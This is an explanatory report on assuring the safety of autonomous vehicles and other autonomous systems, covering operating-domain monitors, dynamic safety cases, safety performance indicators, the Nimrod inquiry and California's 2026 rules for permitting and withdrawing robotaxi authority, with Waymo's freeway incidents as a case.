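| Hand over to a driver on board | 35 seconds | 257 metres |

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) cites experiments in which a human driver took roughly 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car would cover nearly a kilometre in that time.

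Even with enough time, a handover can go wrong. People are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose their driving skills through lack of practice. They may also misunderstand what the system is doing and take over when it is behaving safely. Hawkins and colleagues add that confusion about whether the person or the machine is in control can itself cause an accident.

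One stage of the York guidance explains how to argue that a system stays safe enough outside its intended operating context. The argument is that the system detects when it is leaving its domain, has a strategy for staying safe outside it, and remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

Developers begin by describing the conditions just outside the domain and what could go wrong there. For example, a drone that normally lands when it loses contact with its base should not land if the wind has blown it out to sea. Developers then have to show that the system recognises when it is approaching the boundary, crossing it or re-entering the domain. They consider what would happen if the system recognised this too early, too late or not at all, or if its assessment switched back and forth.

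The system can use a simpler boundary than the written one if the simpler one is stricter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but treats any wind of 12 km/h or more as outside its domain. A car can use the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of heavy rain if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the written limit.

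Developers plan for a system crossing its domain boundary by listing every possible change between being inside or outside the domain, and between operating autonomously or not. Some changes should never occur, such as switching on autonomous mode while outside the domain. Others are safe only under certain conditions. For example, a ship that navigates itself only in wide channels might repeatedly hand control to its crew as the channel narrows and widens, and the crew may not always be ready.

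Finally, developers choose a *minimum risk strategy*, which is what the system should do outside its domain to keep the danger as low as possible. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car has no control over a storm. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the conditions outside the domain that they can imagine. Their guidance also covers only work done before deployment, so it includes no method for checking the safety argument against what happens later.

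Stopping is the obvious strategy for a car, but it can be dangerous in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that safety after a fault depends on when and how a vehicle stops. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that has left its domain unnoticed and can still drive normally, but can no longer carry out the manoeuvre that would make it safe. For example, roadworks might have closed the hard shoulder. If something then goes wrong, whether the vehicle can stop safely may depend on luck. It would be better to write "a safe stopping place is within reach" into the ODD, so that the vehicle slows down or leaves the road while it can still reach one.

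### The monitor's own domain

A monitor also has preconditions. DLR's altitude check needs a correct terrain map, and a rain gauge needs a clear opening. A second device could monitor the rain gauge, but that device would have preconditions too, and so on. Ruchkin and colleagues describe a version of this problem in monitors that predict a vehicle's movements. These monitors often rely on the same models of the vehicle and its sensors that engineers wanted to check.

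A monitor may also fail under the same conditions as the system it monitors. In the runway experiment, the monitor that read the network's internal values detected 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images. Under the heaviest random noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images, the monitor detected only 6% of the errors. The noise seems to have corrupted the internal values as well as the network's output.

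Overlap between the system's dangerous errors and the monitor's misses can matter much more than the monitor's average performance. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error in one in 100 exits from its domain, and the monitor misses 5% of all exits. If the errors and misses are independent, they coincide in 5 of every 10,000 exits. If the monitor instead misses half of the exits in which the system makes a dangerous error, they coincide in 50. The monitor could still miss 5% of exits overall, so testing it separately from the system would not reveal the difference.

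Engineers have three main ways to limit these problems. The first is to make the monitor independent, with its own sensors, data and computer. In the runway experiment, the out-of-distribution detector used only the images, not the network, and it rejected every image with the heaviest noise. Monitors are often only partly independent. DLR used separate sensors for altitude and position, but Torens and colleagues left out the independent hardware that certification would require.

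The second is to keep the monitor simple. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors, which is much harder for a neural network. But they also point out that developers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task. A simple monitor can check that a drone is below 50 metres, but no short list of rules can tell whether an image contains a person.

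The third is to use conservative defaults. The shuttle could treat a missing or outdated rain reading as heavy rain, and set its limits well inside the range where it is known to work. This protects against some faults that nobody anticipated, such as a broken gauge that sends no data, but not against a blocked gauge that keeps reporting zero. Wider margins also cause more unnecessary stops.

Some assumption always remains after these measures, but they can replace one that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. In the earlier example, the shuttle relies on a thermometer to stay off icy roads. A technician can test the thermometer each morning, but someone still has to establish separately that its reading is good evidence of whether the road is icy.

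### A claim that a safety case can support

No developer can show that a system will always detect when it leaves its domain. A more realistic claim is that the system will detect an exit within time t with probability at least p, and then reach a safe state with probability at least q. The time t must be short enough to leave time for the response. If the shuttle has 30 metres of safe road beyond the boundary and needs 12 to stop, its monitor has 18 metres to detect the exit, or about 2.6 seconds at 25 km/h.

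*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides such an argument into parts for an automated truck that drives between freight hubs. These include the claims that the truck measures conditions such as snowfall correctly, that it recognises when those conditions are outside its ODD, and that this recognition leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Waymo car that detected deep water, slowed down and drove on had apparently measured the hazard but did not respond adequately.

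The risk that remains from undetected exits is a product of rates:

**residual risk = λ × (1 − p) × h,**

where λ is how often the system leaves its domain and h is the chance of harm in each exit that it doesn't detect in time. In the example of 100,000 segments, λ is 100 and p is 95%. If h is one in 1,000, undetected exits cause an expected 0.005 injuries, compared with 0.1 if the car had no monitor.

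A complete estimate also has to include exits that the car detects but doesn't handle safely, and harm caused by stopping. Suppose q is 98%, an exit that the car fails to handle is as dangerous as one it doesn't detect, and each stop has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone:

| Source of harm | Expected injuries, 1% false-alarm rate | Expected injuries, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
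| Undetected exits | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Detected exits without a safe state | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Stops, including unnecessary ones | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.018 | 0.009 |

With these numbers, cutting false alarms by 90% would prevent more injuries than detecting every exit from the domain. The result would be different if stopping were safer or undetected exits were more dangerous.

The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 95% takes about 60 independent exits, all detected in time. Showing that p is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000. At the rate in the example, a car would have to drive about 6,000 km to leave its domain 60 times and 300,000 km to leave it 3,000 times. Testers can stage exits to save time, but only of kinds they have thought of. They should also measure h specifically for undetected exits, because the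 conditions that caused the monitor to miss an exit may also impair the rest of the system.

The main difficulty in service is that the system doesn't record the exits it fails to detect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall, as one of the indicators an operator can use to check the safety case across a fleet. To count those misses, the operator needs snowfall records from a source other than the truck, such as roadside weather stations.

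## How does field evidence show that a safety case no longer holds?

Field evidence is evidence about a system in use, such as failure counts, incident reports, maintenance records and the weather-station records that could reveal a snowfall a truck missed. It builds up over days or months, usually across a fleet, whereas an onboard monitor can protect one vehicle within seconds. Engineers can use field evidence to find which statement in the safety case is no longer true.

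### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes that operational data should be able to change the safety argument. In a repeating four-step cycle, engineers identify doubts about the argument and link each to something measurable, monitor those measurements, analyse what the data imply for their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

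Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* gives two examples of rules that could connect the data to the argument. Under the first, if traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, software deletes the branches that depend on that assumption. Under the second, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. For the hospital shuttle, deletion would remove too much. The shuttle's route specification applies to the top claim, so if one crossing moved, software would delete the whole argument, including test results that might still be useful.

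Habli asks how engineers should choose the most important doubts and combine confidence across connected claims, questions the proposal left open. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, add that this early research did not describe how to define the monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them.

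### From a claim to a trigger

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive the monitors from the safety case. Before deployment, engineers ask what could happen in operation to defeat each element of the argument. They write each answer as a *challenge claim* and name the counter-evidence that would support it. For each item of counter-evidence, they choose a monitor (what to observe), a criterion (how to judge it) and a trigger (the result that counts as counter-evidence).

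Their example is a car with a component that detects objects such as pedestrians. The safety case argues from test results and from the way engineers developed the component. Three of the challenges are:

| Challenge | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component performs worse in service than the safety requirement allows | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in the test results |
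| Operating conditions differ from those predicted | Camera images taken inside the operational design domain (ODD) | Light levels, surfaces and colours | Images outside the test distribution |
| The component has changed since deployment | Software version | Any change to the object-detection software | An unapproved version is running |

Other triggers include a change to the car's hardware, a report of a software error, and a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration. A "monitor" can therefore be an office procedure as well as a sensor.

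The trigger for unusual images can fire while every written condition of the ODD holds. It might have detected the low December sun in the earlier example, which still counted as daylight. The trigger for missed pedestrians also gives an early warning. The component in the example did much better in testing than required, so a miss rate 10% worse than in testing would still meet the requirement, but it would suggest that the test results no longer describe the fleet.

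Engineers also need to decide how many miles to count before comparing the rates. Suppose the component missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing (an invented number), so the trigger is 2.2. If engineers checked every 1,000 miles, three misses would exceed the trigger, and three or more would occur by chance in about a third of the checks. Over 200,000 miles, they would expect 400 misses, and the trigger would be 440. If the true rate hadn't changed, the count would exceed 440 only about 2% of the time. If it had risen by 20%, the count would exceed 440 about 96% of the time. A thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover this distance in two days, but a single car would need more than five years.

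It is harder to count the misses in the first place, because a car cannot report a pedestrian it failed to detect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't explain where the count would come from. People could review a sample of recordings, or software could compare the camera's detections with those of another sensor. If the reviewers find only a share c of the misses in service, but testers found all of them before deployment, the trigger will fire only when the true rate exceeds

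**1.1 / c**

times the tested rate. If reviewers find half of the misses, the true rate would have to more than double.

None of the examples concerns permission to operate, but the same steps can cover it. For the shuttle, one challenge to the assumption about the permit is that the regulator has amended the permit. The operator would monitor the regulator's notices, and the trigger would be any change to the permitted route, hours or purpose. The operator could also watch the council's roadworks notices for changes to the surveyed route. A single notice is enough, so no statistics are needed, but someone has to read the notices.

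### From a trigger to a decision

When a trigger fires, engineers carry out an impact assessment. More missed pedestrians could mean that the cars are meeting conditions the tests didn't cover, that some part is performing worse than expected, or that somebody set the trigger badly. The problem might affect the whole fleet or only one region. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy tell engineers to review at least every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. Engineers may have to look beyond those branches, since a drifting camera could undermine claims about several systems that use its images.

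The assessment can end in a rebuttal, which the engineers record in the safety case. For example, they may find that other sensors detected the pedestrians whom the camera missed, so the car as a whole is still safe enough. If they have no rebuttal, the operator has to act, perhaps by lowering the speed limit or keeping the cars out of certain conditions. The engineers state the restriction in the top-level claim until they have fixed the problem. Waymo restricted its cars' scope of operation in this way on the day one drove into floodwater. In an extreme case, the operator may have to ground the fleet.

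Rebuttals are the easiest part of the process to abuse. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would let engineers argue that a trigger fired only once, in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Sometimes this will be true, but almost every incident is unusual when described in enough detail. The rebuttal would be stronger if engineers could use weather or traffic records to show how often such conditions occur.

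### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). Ratiu and colleagues explain that an SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, "fewer than 2.2 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles" could be an SPI if engineers tied it to a claim about object detection.

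*Lagging* indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes. *Leading* indicators are meant to give a warning before serious harm, for example by counting unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. The standard highly recommends that developers compare predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, and recalibrate the leading ones. Developers must also record which version of the product each measurement came from, so that they don't mix results from before and after an update.

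According to Ratiu and colleagues, a breached SPI means that the associated claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach. Whether a breach shows that the claim is false depends on where engineers set the threshold. With the 10% trigger above, a breach can occur while the component still meets its safety requirement. A looser threshold would make a breach more conclusive, but more false claims would go unnoticed.

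A large safety case has too many claims for every one to have an SPI. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, propose choosing the claims about which experts are most uncertain. For each basic claim, an expert gives a decision score D, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and a confidence score C for how much information supports the decision. The formulas are

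belief = D + (C − 1)/2

disbelief = (C + 1)/2 − D,

and the rest, 1 − C, is uncertainty.

They apply this to a driving function for construction zones. One claim is that the car detects an object early enough to avoid it. With D at 0.5 and C at 0.6, belief and disbelief are both 0.3 and uncertainty is 0.4. That uncertainty exceeds their limit of 0.2, so they give the claim a safety performance indicator (SPI) that tracks how often the car detects an object with too little time left before a collision. They don't give a number for the threshold.

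They also multiply the beliefs in the five basic claims to get the belief in the top claim, that the car drives safely through construction zones. The five beliefs range from 0.2 to 0.8, but their product is only 0.017. This product is hard to use for decisions, since even five beliefs of 0.8 would give only 0.33. The choice of SPIs doesn't depend on it, but if every expert confidently accepts a false claim, that claim will have low uncertainty and nobody will monitor it.

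Ratiu and colleagues argue that a set of safety performance indicators (SPIs) can keep a safety case valid under three main conditions: developers have defined enough suitable SPIs, they collect and analyse violations in time, and they respond effectively. They also raise eleven challenges to this argument. For example, the leading indicators may fail to predict an accident, or the analysis may take so long that harm occurs first.

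To detect such problems, they propose eight *meta-SPIs*, which monitor the SPIs themselves. One detects losses that occur without warning from any lower-level SPI. Another detects repeated violations after the operator has supposedly dealt with the cause. A third detects new violations of an SPI before engineers have finished analysing the previous one. For example, suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives 100 miles a day, and the fleet violates an SPI once every million miles. Engineers have ten days to analyse each violation before the next one. If the fleet grows to 10,000 cars, they have one day, although the cars are no more dangerous per mile.

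The meta-SPI for backlogs can reveal trouble before an accident, but the one for unpredicted losses can reveal it only after a loss has occurred. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of meta-SPIs as incomplete and had not yet validated it.

### Practical drift

Field evidence can also reveal changes the operator made. Operators sometimes loosen a safety measure for sensible reasons, such as saving time in good weather. If nothing goes wrong, they may loosen another. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe this as *practical drift*, in which a system gradually comes to run at a higher risk than anyone approved. They compare it to drivers keeping up with traffic moving faster than the speed limit. Drift can also undermine the system's authority to operate if the regulator's permission depended on the original measures.

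Denney and Pai's framework calculates how much risk has changed using a *bow-tie diagram*, which connects the causes of a hazard to its possible consequences and shows the barriers in between. Each cause has a probability of occurring, and each barrier has a probability of working. Engineers can update these probabilities with field data and recalculate the risk of each consequence. Denney and Pai note that earlier methods could show which part of an argument was in doubt, but did not calculate the change in risk.

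One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow a runway's center line. One barrier against running off the side disengages the network when its position estimates become unreliable. This barrier worked 24 times in 32 flight tests, so its estimated chance of working is 75%.

After deployment, the operator wants to fit more aircraft onto the runway and lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Engineers keep counting failures by the original requirement, so a disengagement that is too late by that standard is still a failure. In ten taxi operations, they count four. The new estimate is

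(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 71%.

They also raise the estimated chance that the runway markings are hard to see, from 5% to 6.7%. The probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, so the *risk ratio* (the new probability divided by the approved one) is about 1.5. Both probabilities fall in the same "low" risk category, so an operator who looked only at the category would see no change. If the operator also lets the emergency brakes act later, the probability rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and over the permitted limit, even if no accident has occurred.

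The risk ratio can reveal drift early, but the data in the example need more careful treatment. Denney and Pai count all ten operations as tests of the barrier, yet assume the markings were hard to see in only four. If the aircraft didn't need the barrier in the other six, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and the estimate should be 24/36, or 67%.

Ten operations are also too few for a reliable alarm. Denney and Pai propose an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time, exactly as in the tests, would break this limit in about 47% of such samples. (The other numbers are purely illustrative. The paper's example of a permitted limit, one runway departure per million operations, is stricter than even the approved risk in the calculation.)

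Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from changes in the environment, but the same calculation can include both. Engineers can raise the probability of a cause that becomes more common, such as rain obscuring the markings, but only if the diagram already includes that cause.

### Updating the argument automatically

Revising a safety case by hand is slow, and engineers can easily miss a claim that depends on an old result. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work using *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has certain properties.

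In one example, a robot patrols a nuclear storage site, slowing down when radiation passes one threshold and stopping at a higher one. Software checks every state that a model of the robot can reach and calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a change to the list of required properties, the software repeats the probability calculations and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument.

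Abeywickrama and colleagues also want the safety argument to respond to field data. Engineers can tag a claim with what to monitor, the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim, and the cost of producing new evidence. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, software would reopen the claim, and engineers would decide which evidence to replace first. So far, the team has built only the part for use before deployment, and engineers still have to add the tags by hand.

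Checking the operating domain requires comparing the model's assumed rates of radiation events and navigation errors with the rates in the real building. If radiation rises more often than the model assumes, repeating the calculation with the old rates will produce the old answer. The safety case would then have a new date and a recently checked proof, but would no longer describe the conditions in the building.

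Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use field data to change the confidence in a claim directly. *Subjective logic* divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

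More evidence of either kind therefore reduces uncertainty.

They test the method in a driving simulator, with a neural network that detects traffic cones. Before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about its performance, although they add some uncertainty because the test data may not be good enough. While the simulated car drives, a safety performance indicator (SPI) checks camera frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a certain distance.

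Let ω be the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI the opinion from the latest ten frames. The update rule is

**new ω = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI).**

The operator ⊕ combines the old and new evidence. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so evidence of violations becomes a challenge to the claim, and ⊠ applies that challenge by moving some belief to disbelief while leaving uncertainty unchanged. Violations therefore count twice, once as ordinary evidence and once as a penalty. Herd and colleagues chose this so that confidence falls quickly after a violation and recovers slowly.

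Suppose a claim starts with 90 observations in favour and 8 against, giving a belief of 0.90. The next ten frames contain two violations. Adding these ten frames to the earlier counts would lower belief only to 98/110, or 0.89. The disbelief from the ten frames alone is 2/12, or one sixth. If the penalty then removes one sixth of the 0.89, belief falls to 0.74.

Herd and colleagues show three scenarios. In the first, violations accumulate, so belief falls and uncertainty turns into disbelief. In the second, no violations occur and belief gradually rises. In the third, a short drive at night provides too little evidence to remove the uncertainty. The numbers move in the intended direction in each scenario, but this doesn't show that they are good estimates of safety.

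The details of the SPI matter more than the update rule. The network missed only about 4% of cones before deployment, but if it missed 30% in every frame afterwards, it would never cause a violation and belief in the claim would keep rising. Frames with no cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road could raise belief in the claim too.

Belief may also recover quickly after a violation. In the example above, 18 groups of frames without a violation would bring it back above 0.90, which takes 18 seconds at ten frames per second. The method assumes that the groups are independent, but a car that passes the same row of cones for 18 seconds is nearly repeating one test. Herd and colleagues plan to account for this correlation in later work. They also suggest recording every decision. The operator could keep a claim open until an engineer had explained the violation.

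Finally, the simulator has the position of every cone, so it can count the missed cones exactly. On a real road, the operator would again need an independent way to find them.

### The Nimrod inquiry

All these methods assume that the safety case is worth keeping up to date. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the government's inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

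The Nimrod safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been present for decades, including the position of a pipe that dated from 1969. According to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report on the inquiry, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record had encouraged the people preparing the safety case to treat it as a formality. With proper care, they could have prevented the fire. Habli quotes the inquiry's warning about a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

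Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, notes that this confirmation bias is thought to have contributed to the Nimrod accident. Leveson would rather have people look for ways the system could be unsafe. She has also pointed out that there is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, acknowledge that supporters have justified safety cases by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments.

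Supporters of safety cases disagree about how much of the criticism to accept. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney says people have "unfairly criticized" safety cases as documents that companies get approved and then forget. He wants engineers to use the safety case to guide their work and update it as they learn more. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact and paperwork exercises are weaknesses in current practice. Diemert also reports that people have largely treated safety cases as one-off documents for approving deployment. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases", which, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, should be proportionate, easy to understand and "home-grown".

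The counter-evidence method is a better response than more frequent updates because it makes engineers look for reasons they might be wrong. If they write down before deployment that a 10% increase in missed pedestrians would challenge the safety case, they will find it harder to dismiss that increase later. But the people who choose the challenges may share the assumptions behind the safety case. If nobody on the Nimrod team suspected the pipe, the team might still have missed it after challenging every written claim. Monitoring only the claims experts feel uncertain about would be especially poor at testing the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

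Incident reports can help identify hazards that are missing from the safety argument. Habli argues that accidents are rarely complete surprises, and that the relevant information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. The Patriot failure at Dhahran is an example, since the US Army already had data showing the timing problem.

Someone therefore has to be responsible for acting on counter-evidence. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy require operators to identify the organisations that will collect the data and review the triggers. For cars, these could include the manufacturer, fleet owners, repair garages and private owners, possibly in several countries. A garage may know that a camera is out of alignment, while only the manufacturer knows which claims depend on it. That information has to reach the manufacturer, and somebody there needs the power to restrict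 the fleet. It would also help to give this person a deadline and to have an outsider review any rebuttal of the evidence, since the company loses money whenever its cars stop.

### How much testing have these methods had in the field?

No published study has tested most of these methods in service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left observation during operation to future work, and Laxman and colleagues had not yet gathered field data. Denney and Pai had a preliminary software tool and used made-up numbers, while Herd and colleagues used a simulator. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), who study robots that work alongside people, say in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

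*Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes software that uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to track which claims are still valid. In safe.trAIn, a rail project that Diemert describes, engineers update the safety case as they develop the system and use SPIs to check claims about the transparency of its AI model. Independent assessors review each version, concentrating on the latest changes. The project shows that a development team can keep a safety case current, but not that the SPIs would reveal a dangerous change on a working railway.

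Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described the safety assessment of automated road vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". CERTAIN, an EU-funded project, is developing a system to monitor vehicles throughout their lives because periodic inspections were not designed for automated driving.

A useful trial would compare fleets that use these methods with similar fleets that rely on ordinary incident reporting. It would measure how soon each operator noticed a false claim in its safety case, how many alarms were unnecessary, and how long the operator took to act. Since serious failures are rare, researchers could begin with past recalls. They could give engineers the safety case as it stood before the problem appeared, ask them to choose triggers without knowing what happened, and check whether the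 field data would have set off any of them before the recall.

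## Who authorises driverless cars, and how is authority withdrawn?

Field evidence can lead to a shutdown only if someone with the power to stop the fleet sees it and acts. The operator always has that power. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that let companies run driverless cars on public roads, has it too. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and in November it barred Waymo's robotaxis from every freeway in the state.

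Several other bodies also regulate driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. The DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval to start a service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo updated its passenger safety plan because of the enlargement, and the commission ruled on the updated plan in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). A car can therefore be authorised to drive on a street but not to carry passengers there. The federal regulator, NHTSA, oversees recalls of defective vehicles but doesn't license robotaxi services.

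### What a company must show

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for *deployment*, which means operating outside a testing programme. The manufacturer must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, with evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

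California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument that engineering work has ensured that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Unlike the British definitions, this one doesn't limit the claim to a stated environment, but the description must cover the operational design domain (ODD) and explain how the company investigates incidents and feeds the lessons back into its safety management.

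California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must first test a light autonomous vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver. Before applying to deploy it as a driverless vehicle, the manufacturer must then test it for at least 50,000 miles without a driver, on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage.

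A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a failure would support a claim of at most 60 failures per million miles. The rules don't specify how to divide the miles among the conditions in the ODD. If work zones made up 0.1% of them, the cars would have driven only 50 miles in work zones, and having no failures there would be compatible with a rate of one every 17 miles. The mileage requirement can reveal that a system is plainly not ready, but most of the evidence for safety has to come from elsewhere.

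The manufacturer must also identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are designed to be "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it. In the same application, it must describe how a vehicle reacts outside the ODD. A vehicle that couldn't drive itself there would have little need for such a plan, so the certification is best read as a statement of the design's aim. This aim is easy to achieve for a boundary on a map but much harder for one that depends on weather or temporary cones, because the car must first detect that it has crossed the boundary. The article doesn't name any test that a vehicle must pass at the boundary.

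The manufacturer must also certify that it has a process for continually updating its maps as the physical environment changes. It should consider reliable public information where appropriate, which for the hospital shuttle would mean reading the council's roadworks notices. But the manufacturer certifies only that it has a process, so the certification could remain true even if the process missed the new crossing.

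### Changing a permit

A company needs the DMV's approval before it makes certain changes to its service. These include operating on a new type of road or in a new area, raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, adding a new vehicle model, changing its operating hours, and removing a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. To apply, the company must submit an updated description of the safety case and drive at least another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD.

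The list includes only changes that the company makes. It doesn't cover changes in the surroundings, such as long-running road repairs, and it leaves out software updates that keep the service's limits unchanged. The permit also has no expiry date and remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the company doesn't have to show at fixed intervals that its original assumptions still hold.

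### Withdrawing authority

The rules provide four main ways to limit or withdraw authority:

| Measure | Who uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation | The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |
| Emergency zone | An emergency official, such as a dispatcher or firefighter | The company must tell its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
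| Restriction | The DMV | Fewer cars, a smaller ODD, shorter hours or a test driver on board |
| Suspension or revocation | The DMV | The affected cars stop until the DMV accepts that the company has dealt with the problem |

Police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance since 1 July 2026. The section that creates these notices doesn't attach a fine, so they work mainly as a source of information. An emergency zone, by contrast, ends permission to be on particular streets for as long as the official specifies. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the text sets no deadline for the last car to leave. (The next section covers how such an instruction reaches a vehicle.)

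California's DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It can act immediately on certain grounds, including misleading safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system, or an *imminent hazard*, which it defines as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury unless operations are stopped or reduced before an investigation can be completed. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, before a hearing officer who works for the DMV. An immediate order stays in force in the meantime.

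To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. The rules don't specify how much evidence is enough.

Revocation is rare. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost its permits, which covered deployment and driverless testing. It lost them after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

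### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in California in November 2025, before the new rules existed. Its freeway service is therefore a better test of the new powers to withdraw authority than of the new approval requirements.

The problem began with the ramp closures in Phoenix described earlier, where NHTSA's recall report lists one entry into a construction zone on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of planned closures. After seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May, the committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

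Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 driving systems, which covered every vehicle capable of driverless freeway travel. The new software also slowed a car that detected it might be inside a construction zone, and Waymo let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one. All its driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June.

According to the recall report, Waymo "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The company may have started without public passengers. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that the May restriction was voluntary. If so, its permit still covered freeways, and it could decide for itself when the fix was good enough.

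*Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another driverless Waymo then tried to pass a *traffic break* on Interstate 280, where California Highway Patrol officers were using their cars to hold back traffic while others cleared debris. Officers moved their cars to block it, and it eventually moved back into line.

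*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) dates the traffic break to 6 November, while *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) dates it to 10 November. Whichever date is correct, Waymo had not stopped all driverless freeway travel after the Burlingame incursion, although it had done so the day after the May incursion.

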